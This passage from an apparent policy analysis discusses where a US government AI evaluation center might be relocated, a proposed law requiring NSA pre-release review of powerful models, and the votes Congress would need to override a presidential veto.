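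The value of moving the center would depend on where it went. The draft Great American AI Act would take it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, whose purpose of promoting economic growth may conflict with a finding that delays a profitable product. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered the departments of Energy, War or State instead. Energy has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The Department of War would be a poor choice for anyone worried about Burns's removal, because the department's dispute with Anthropic seems to have contributed to that removal.

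Political control would matter even more if developers needed the evaluator's approval to release a model. The American AI Security Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in the House on 10 November, would require developers to submit powerful models to the NSA before release. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deployment, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days for each review, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. A president could therefore help a company release its model by delaying the review past the deadline.

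From January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Trump could still veto a law that limited his control of the center. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, at least 11 of them from Republicans. Some Republicans support the center, but it is easier for them to vote for its budget or ask for its reports than to override a president of their own party. Committees can issue subpoenas without Trump's signature, so Congress may learn who ordered the halt, and why staff left, well before it can pass a law to protect the center.
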